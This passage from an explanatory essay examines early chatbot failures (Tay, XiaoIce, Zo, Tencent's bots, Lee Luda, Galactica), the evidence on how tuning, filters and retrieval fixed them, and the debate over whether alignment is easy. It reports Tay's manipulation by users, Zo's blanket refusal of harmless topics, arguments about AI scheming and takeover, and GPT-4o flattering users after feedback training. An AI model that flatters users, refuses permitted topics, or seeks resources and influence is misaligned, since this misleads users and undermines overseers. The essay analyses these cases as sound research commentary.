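GPT-4's result doesn't hold for all tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The version with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested.

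### Size, declining and tuning

When OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained the drop in hallucinations by saying, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Fortune (2023) reported that his colleague Jakub Pachocki gave part of the credit to the model's greater size and larger training data. The fall from 55% to 18% in Walters and Wilder's audit therefore reflects at least three changes.

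Naser's audit has the same limitation when it compares successive models. These are the shares of references without a match, by the looser standard:

| Comparison | Main difference | Unmatched references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5-mini | Newer generation | 16.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 → Claude Haiku 4.5 | Newer generation | 19.2% → 22.8% |
| GPT-5-nano → GPT-5-mini | Larger model | 17.8% → 9.3% |
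| Llama 4 Scout → Llama 4 Maverick | Larger model | 18.0% → 11.8% |

Larger models did better in both families, probably because they can memorise more titles, but newer models did not always do better. All of these models were tuned, so the comparisons don't show what tuning achieved.

A model's size seems to have little effect on how readily it declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a large set of questions that have no definite answer or omit necessary details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters recognised such questions about equally often.

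Kirichenko and colleagues also isolated the effect of tuning by testing a Llama base model and Tülu 3, a tuned version whose makers published a copy after each stage. Instruction tuning and DPO made the model decline to answer more often when it should. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, made it decline less often, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. In a separate comparison, training models to reason reduced appropriate declining by 24% on average.

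The best models scored almost perfectly on questions from Known Unknowns, the task on which Galactica had done worse than guessing. The scoring differed, but that probably doesn't explain such a large improvement. However, some models almost never declined to answer another set of questions, which were medical and had missing details. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about research papers that did not exist, but were more likely to guess about real papers with few citations. The training data may have included just enough about those papers to make a guess worthwhile.

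Reinforcement learning can teach models to decline to answer if the reward encourages it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) started with a version of Qwen3-8B that made incorrect claims 61.9% of the time in long answers. Further instruction tuning on its more factual answers lowered this by 1.0 percentage point, and DPO lowered it by 8.5. Reinforcement learning worked better when the reward depended on checking the answer against retrieved documents, and the model learned to decline when it was uncertain.

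These experiments isolate the effect of tuning, but they measure factual claims, confidence or declining to answer rather than references, while the audits that count references compare models that differ in many ways besides tuning. Researchers could measure how tuning affects fabricated references with Olmo 3, whose makers published the base model and the model from every later stage of training. The test would be to ask each version for sources on the same subjects, without search, and look up every title. The base model would need the request written as an unfinished bibliography, much as Galactica did.

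## Other explanations for the change, and what has been inferred from it

Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica are a selective sample. All three failed in English, in front of American journalists, and Meta released two of them within four months. Elsewhere, untuned chatbots ran for years, and companies withdrew other chatbots over faults that tuning could not have fixed.

### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 and later based Tay on it. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) reported 660 million users, counting everyone who had subscribed. They worked for Microsoft and were describing their own product, but they explained its design in far more detail than the company ever did for Tay.

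XiaoIce mostly answered messages by searching a database of earlier exchanges. It retrieved up to 400 candidate replies, added others from a small neural network and from lectures and news articles, and ranked them all. By 2018, 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations.

Hostile users could have exploited such a design, because an ugly exchange with one person might resurface in a chat with another. Before exchanges entered the database, Microsoft's software removed inappropriate content and kept only replies that suited XiaoIce's persona, a sympathetic 18-year-old girl. The persona came from an analysis of millions of people's conversations. Engineers set aside the people who swore or bullied and found that most of the rest were young women.

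Zhou and colleagues describe neither instruction tuning nor RLHF. Microsoft did measure users' reactions, mainly by counting the turns in each conversation (23 on average). But it used the counts to decide which features to keep, and conversation length doesn't reliably measure whether a conversation was decent.

Microsoft built Tay and XiaoIce on related designs, without modern tuning, but only Tay collapsed within a day. Their users may explain part of the difference. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese censorship had protected XiaoIce, because people who could lose their accounts held back and censors would delete any messages teaching the bot about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

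Censorship can't explain the case of Zo, Microsoft's English-language successor to Tay. Zo ran from December 2016 until September 2019, mostly on messaging apps. Microsoft kept it running even after it called Windows 10 spyware and told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent.

Zo avoided many risky subjects altogether. In a 2018 Quartz article, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin showed that it refused to discuss the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even when the user's remark was friendly, but would discuss Christianity. The same crude blocking later made Galactica's demo reject "AIDS".

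Zo closed before OpenAI offered its first tuned models to customers, and nothing suggests that Microsoft had used similar training. An untuned chatbot could evidently stay available to American users for almost three years if it spoke mainly in private and avoided enough questions. Microsoft published no failure rates for Zo or Tay, so it is unknown whether Zo misbehaved less often.

### Tencent's bots

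XiaoIce was also withdrawn, but only from one platform. In March 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent added XiaoIce, under its Chinese name XiaoBing, to its messaging app QQ, along with BabyQ, a chatbot Tencent had developed with the Beijing company Turing Robot.

The BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* describes replies that users shared online. When a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party", BabyQ asked whether such a corrupt regime could last forever. SBS's *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue* describes a screenshot in which XiaoBing told a user that its "China dream was to go to America". Screenshots are easy to fake, but Tencent had removed both bots by early August. This Week in Asia's *My China Dream is moving to the United States* reported that it was unclear whether Tencent had censored itself or obeyed a government order.

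That Friday, Reuters tried BabyQ on the website of its developer, Turing Robot, and asked whether it liked the party. "How about we change the topic," it replied. The company said it already censored conversations containing sensitive words, so the change probably came from extending those filters. Tuning is an unlikely explanation for a change made within days in 2017.

Today's Chinese chatbots use far more capable language models, and their makers do tune them, but their answers to such questions look much the same. When Reporters Without Borders asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention, for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, one reply ended with "Let's change the subject." A user who sees only that reply can't tell whether it came from training or from a filter.

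The case also shows how much a withdrawal depends on the operator's standards. When BabyQ was asked whether democracy was good, it answered, "There needs to be democracy!", which few companies outside China would have treated as a malfunction.

### Lee Luda, withdrawn and rebuilt

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda comes closer to a before-and-after test, because its maker withdrew, rebuilt and relaunched it. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021, after users posted sexual conversations with it and offensive remarks it had made about women and lesbians.

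An early version of Luda followed XiaoIce's design, according to *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of university slides. The version Scatter Lab released also chose its replies from a database. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that it picked from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app. So when Luda said something hateful, a real person had probably written it in a private message to someone else.

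Scatter Lab had tested Luda for about six months with some 2,000 people and banned biased and violent words that came up. In *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, admitted that this was insufficient once 820,000 people were talking to Luda. There had been one tester for every 410 users, and the testers had less reason to provoke it. Kim also said a sentence like "I don't like that person" can be harmless or discriminatory depending on what came before it. A list of banned words doesn't account for that context.

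The relaunch came on 27 October 2022, less than three weeks before Galactica's demo opened. The model sizes and conversation lengths below come from Yoon, who does not date the earlier model:

| | Luda's earlier model | Luda 2.0 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 130 million parameters | 2.3 billion parameters |
| Source of replies | Sentences chosen from a database | Sentences written by the model |
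| Earlier conversation it could use | 15 turns | 30 turns |
| Main protections | Banned words, at the 2020 launch | Further fine-tuning, abuse detection and penalties for abusive users |

Tuning was part of this change, though apparently not RLHF. Seungjin Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* describes a step called "Relationship Point Fine-tuning", which taught the model conversational principles for building close relationships. This is closer to instruction tuning than to RLHF, and its stated purpose was friendship more than safety. Scatter Lab also said in 2021 that three people would check the data for discrimination.

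Scatter Lab reported that 99.56% of the new version's replies in a random sample were safe, against a target of 99%. About one reply in 227 was therefore unsafe. BlenderBot 3's rate of unsafe replies in ordinary conversations was 0.59%, or one in 170, but the languages, users and judges were all different. More importantly, Scatter Lab gave no matching figure for the 2020 version. The relaunch is encouraging, but the company changed so much at once that the result can't be attributed to tuning alone.

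Tuning also had nothing to do with Luda's other major failure, the use of people's private messages without their consent. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000 at the time) for using messages from some 600,000 people in this way. Making the model write its own sentences reduced the risk that it would repeat a private message, although generative models can still memorise text. It did not remedy the company's earlier use of the messages. A class action over the data reached judgment in a Seoul court in June 2025 and then went to appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

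Scatter Lab has since made more direct use of human preferences. Its role-play app Zeta often asks users to choose between two replies, and the company retrains the model on their choices. Moon (2025), in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, reports that the aim is to find the most engaging reply, and quotes the product lead as saying accuracy "is not the point". The reporters easily steered one Zeta character, a shy student, into erotic exchanges, on a service that teenagers use heavily.

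Zeta's method resembles the comparison step in RLHF, though Scatter Lab has not said whether it uses a separate reward model. The company's first chatbot had no such training and its latest has a great deal, but this does not mean the latest is safer, because users are choosing what they enjoy.

### Why ChatGPT survived Galactica's faults

ChatGPT invented facts from its first day, as Galactica had two weeks earlier. The people who built the two systems have given several explanations for why only Galactica was withdrawn, and most had some stake in the answer.

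Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big, and that Meta, given another chance, "would just manage the release". This explanation implies that Galactica was a good model presented badly. Pineau had an interest in that conclusion, as head of the organisation that built the model. But OpenAI did promise far less for ChatGPT than Meta had for Galactica, which fits her explanation.

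Yann LeCun put more weight on hostility towards Meta, complaining that people had said Galactica would destroy the fabric of society. Ross Taylor partly agreed in the interview with Lambert, recalling that many people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election. He thought the language model revolution was never going to start at one of the big technology companies, because they had too much reputational baggage.

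This is probably partly true, but Meta faced the same hostility in August 2022, when it kept BlenderBot 3 online despite the bad press. Hostility may have made the reaction to Galactica harsher without being enough to force a withdrawal. This explanation also doesn't address the complaint from scientists such as Michael Black that the model had got their own subjects wrong. LeCun had promoted Galactica and Taylor had led the project, so both had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed the audience, although Taylor has also freely criticised the team's decisions.

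Taylor doubted that a better model would have helped at all, and was "not too sure" about RLHF. This is a judgement about whether the demo would have survived, not whether its output would have improved. Lambert mentioned in the interview that Galactica would fail at a plain request for a poem about a sad goldfish, but would do well if the user wrote the request as a document heading. Instruction tuning is designed to make such rephrasing unnecessary. Taylor's doubt is still reasonable, because InstructGPT accepted absurd premises even after RLHF.

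Taylor made a better point: as a tool for finding scientific information, Galactica was compared with search engines, whose users care most about whether the facts are right. A language model gives up some accuracy in exchange for the ability to combine ideas and write something new. ChatGPT was released as a general conversational assistant, so it could please some users with a limerick or a cover letter while giving others a false citation. Galactica's demo offered literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, which a false statement spoils. This difference explains why false statements did less damage to ChatGPT, even if it made them just as often.

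The response to ChatGPT surprised OpenAI's own staff. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work there, told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors. The same basic models had been on OpenAI's API for almost a year. According to Leike, the difference was that the system held a dialogue, was easy to reach and was better aligned with what people wanted from it.

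Leike's team had developed that alignment training, so the emphasis is unsurprising. The chronology supports only part of the claim. InstructGPT had been OpenAI's default model since January 2022, and it caused much less excitement than ChatGPT did ten months later. ChatGPT added both tuning for dialogue and a free website with a chat box. OpenAI could have separated their effects by first putting InstructGPT on the same website, but as far as anyone knows it never did.

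The companies also differed in how much they stood to lose by withdrawing a model. Taylor told Lambert that language models were not a priority for Meta when Galactica came out, so Meta lost little by taking down the demo. OpenAI's whole business was language models. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and hoped to take users from Google, which may explain why it kept Bing's chat mode open after the Sydney conversations. Commercial stakes give a company a reason to repair a chatbot while the public is using it, though they don't by themselves make the chatbot behave better.

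### Failures and their likely remedies

The causes of these failures call for different repairs. In the table below, strong evidence means a controlled comparison, or a remedy that removes the cause outright. Moderate evidence comes from similar systems, or from a change that outsiders saw but couldn't isolate from other changes. Weak evidence is testimony, or a before-and-after comparison in which many things changed.

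| Failure | Likely remedies | Evidence for them |
|---|---|---|
| Tay repeated text that users dictated | Product design: remove the command | Strong, because the trick can't work without it |
| Tay may have learned abuse from users | Fixed weights; review of stored messages | Strong that the two together prevent poisoning; weak that poisoning happened |
| Tay gave offensive replies nobody dictated | Filters that read question and answer together; tuning | Moderate for both, from other models |
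| BlenderBot 3 made offensive remarks | Tuning on safety examples; filters | Strong for further tuning in ordinary conversations; moderate for both remedies with hostile users |
| BlenderBot 3 got current facts wrong | Better retrieval; tuning to use sources properly | Weak for both, because nobody traced the errors |
| Galactica fabricated references | Retrieval, or deletion of titles missing from an index; tuning to decline | Strong for retrieval in newer models; weak for tuning, which no audit has isolated |
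| Galactica wrote articles on absurd premises | Tuning with examples of false premises | Moderate, because tuned models decline more often when they should |
| Readers expected reliable science from Galactica | Product framing | Weak: mostly testimony from interested people |
| Luda made hateful remarks | Reviewed data; tuning; filters | Weak for each, because Scatter Lab changed them together |
| Luda drew on private messages | Consent and removal of personal details | Strong, because they address the violation directly |
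| BabyQ gave political answers | Filters | Moderate: it deflected such questions within days |

Fixed weights often get too much credit. They stop users from retraining a model, but XiaoIce could have repeated abuse without any change to its weights, by retrieving a stored conversation. Reviewing what gets stored is just as important. SimSimi, a Korean chatbot that lets users teach it replies, caused controversy in Thailand in 2012 after people taught it profanity and criticism of politicians.

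Filters and tuning are often interchangeable from the user's side. In Anthropic's red-teaming experiment, the filtered model was as hard to attack as the largest RLHF model. But filters tend to make a chatbot evasive, as Zo's users discovered, while well-chosen tuning examples can teach it to answer the harmless question and decline the harmful one. Microsoft could already build a fairly safe chatbot in 2016 by having it change the subject whenever a risky word came up. Tuning therefore probably did more to make safe assistants useful than to make them safe.

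The evidence that tuning explains the change is strongest for BlenderBot 3, which Meta had already tuned before launch. The main remedy for Tay was deleting a command, and the main remedy for Galactica's references was looking them up.

### From better chatbots to easier alignment

Some people conclude that if a little tuning turned unruly text generators into polite assistants, alignment may be easier than many researchers feared. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, and the hard question is whether this will remain possible when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them.

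Leike made a careful version of the optimists' case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. A few years earlier, researchers had expected advanced AI to come from agents that learned by winning games and knew little about human values. Language models start out knowing a lot about what people want, and InstructGPT had shown that human feedback could make them act on it with modest resources. Leike didn't expect human feedback to remain enough, because people will struggle to judge work they couldn't do themselves. The plan was to build AI aligned well enough to help with alignment research, on the theory that checking research is easier than producing it.

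The 2022 technical argument rests on comparing InstructGPT with its own base model, which is much better evidence than the difference between two products from rival companies. It doesn't depend on Tay or Galactica. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that the remaining problems were hard to get right. He was criticizing OpenAI's priorities and didn't withdraw the earlier argument.

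Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in *AI is easy to control* (2023), putting the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers have far more control over a neural network than parents have over a child, because developers can inspect and adjust every weight and rerun the same test as often as they like. They also expected models to learn human values early, since those values appear in almost everything people write. In a later essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they disputed a theoretical argument for expecting AI to scheme against its developers, and relied very little on the record of chatbots.

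Belrose and Pope argued that jailbreaks show models are easy to control, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user wants. They were replying to people who cite jailbreaks as proof that tuning fails. By their reasoning, Grok was under good control in July 2025, when it followed instructions to match the tone of extremist posts. Their argument is a fair point against the idea that such models pursue goals of their own. But it also implies that whoever writes the input may be able to steer the model, and the people Grok insulted had written none of that input.

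Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing alignment methods for weaknesses, presented the sceptics' case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). Hubinger accepted that current models were mostly quite well aligned, but still expected serious trouble because developers had barely encountered the hard part of the problem. Feedback works when people can tell whether a chatbot's reply is rude or unhelpful, but they may not be able to judge the work of a system that understands a subject better than they do. Hubinger also worried that training models on long tasks in the real world could reward them for gaining resources and influence.

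Whether better chatbots favour either side depends on how surprising they would be if the other side were right. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of "easy" after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | easy) / P(evidence | hard)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They think the probability that assistants would have improved on Tay and Galactica is 95% if alignment is easy and 85% if it is hard. The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, so seeing the improvement raises their confidence that alignment is easy from 50% to about 53%.

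The second figure should be high because much of the improvement didn't depend on solving alignment. Companies could remove a "repeat after me" command, connect a search engine, or write a more modest launch post. Even the improvement from tuning mostly concerned replies that a crowdworker could judge in a few seconds, and Hubinger's argument implies that tuning would succeed there too. So optimists can validly infer only a little from this baseline. It does rule out the extreme view that human feedback could not even make a language model polite, but few serious sceptics believed that.

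The sceptics' argument from later scandals is no stronger. Grok's praise of Hitler, nine years after Tay's, doesn't show that the industry has learned nothing. One company's bad instructions are poor evidence about what careful tuning can do, and a list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate. Hubinger's argument avoids this mistake, but the withdrawn systems don't directly support it either, because they can't show how a superhuman system would behave, whether well or badly.

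The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is more directly relevant to the dispute than any of the three withdrawn systems. Human judgement worked for Galactica, since scientists spotted its errors within hours, but users' approval had helped train GPT-4o to flatter them. This is a mild, early form of what Hubinger fears, because feedback rewarded behaviour that the developers did not want. OpenAI could reverse the update within days only because people can still recognise flattery once they see enough of it.
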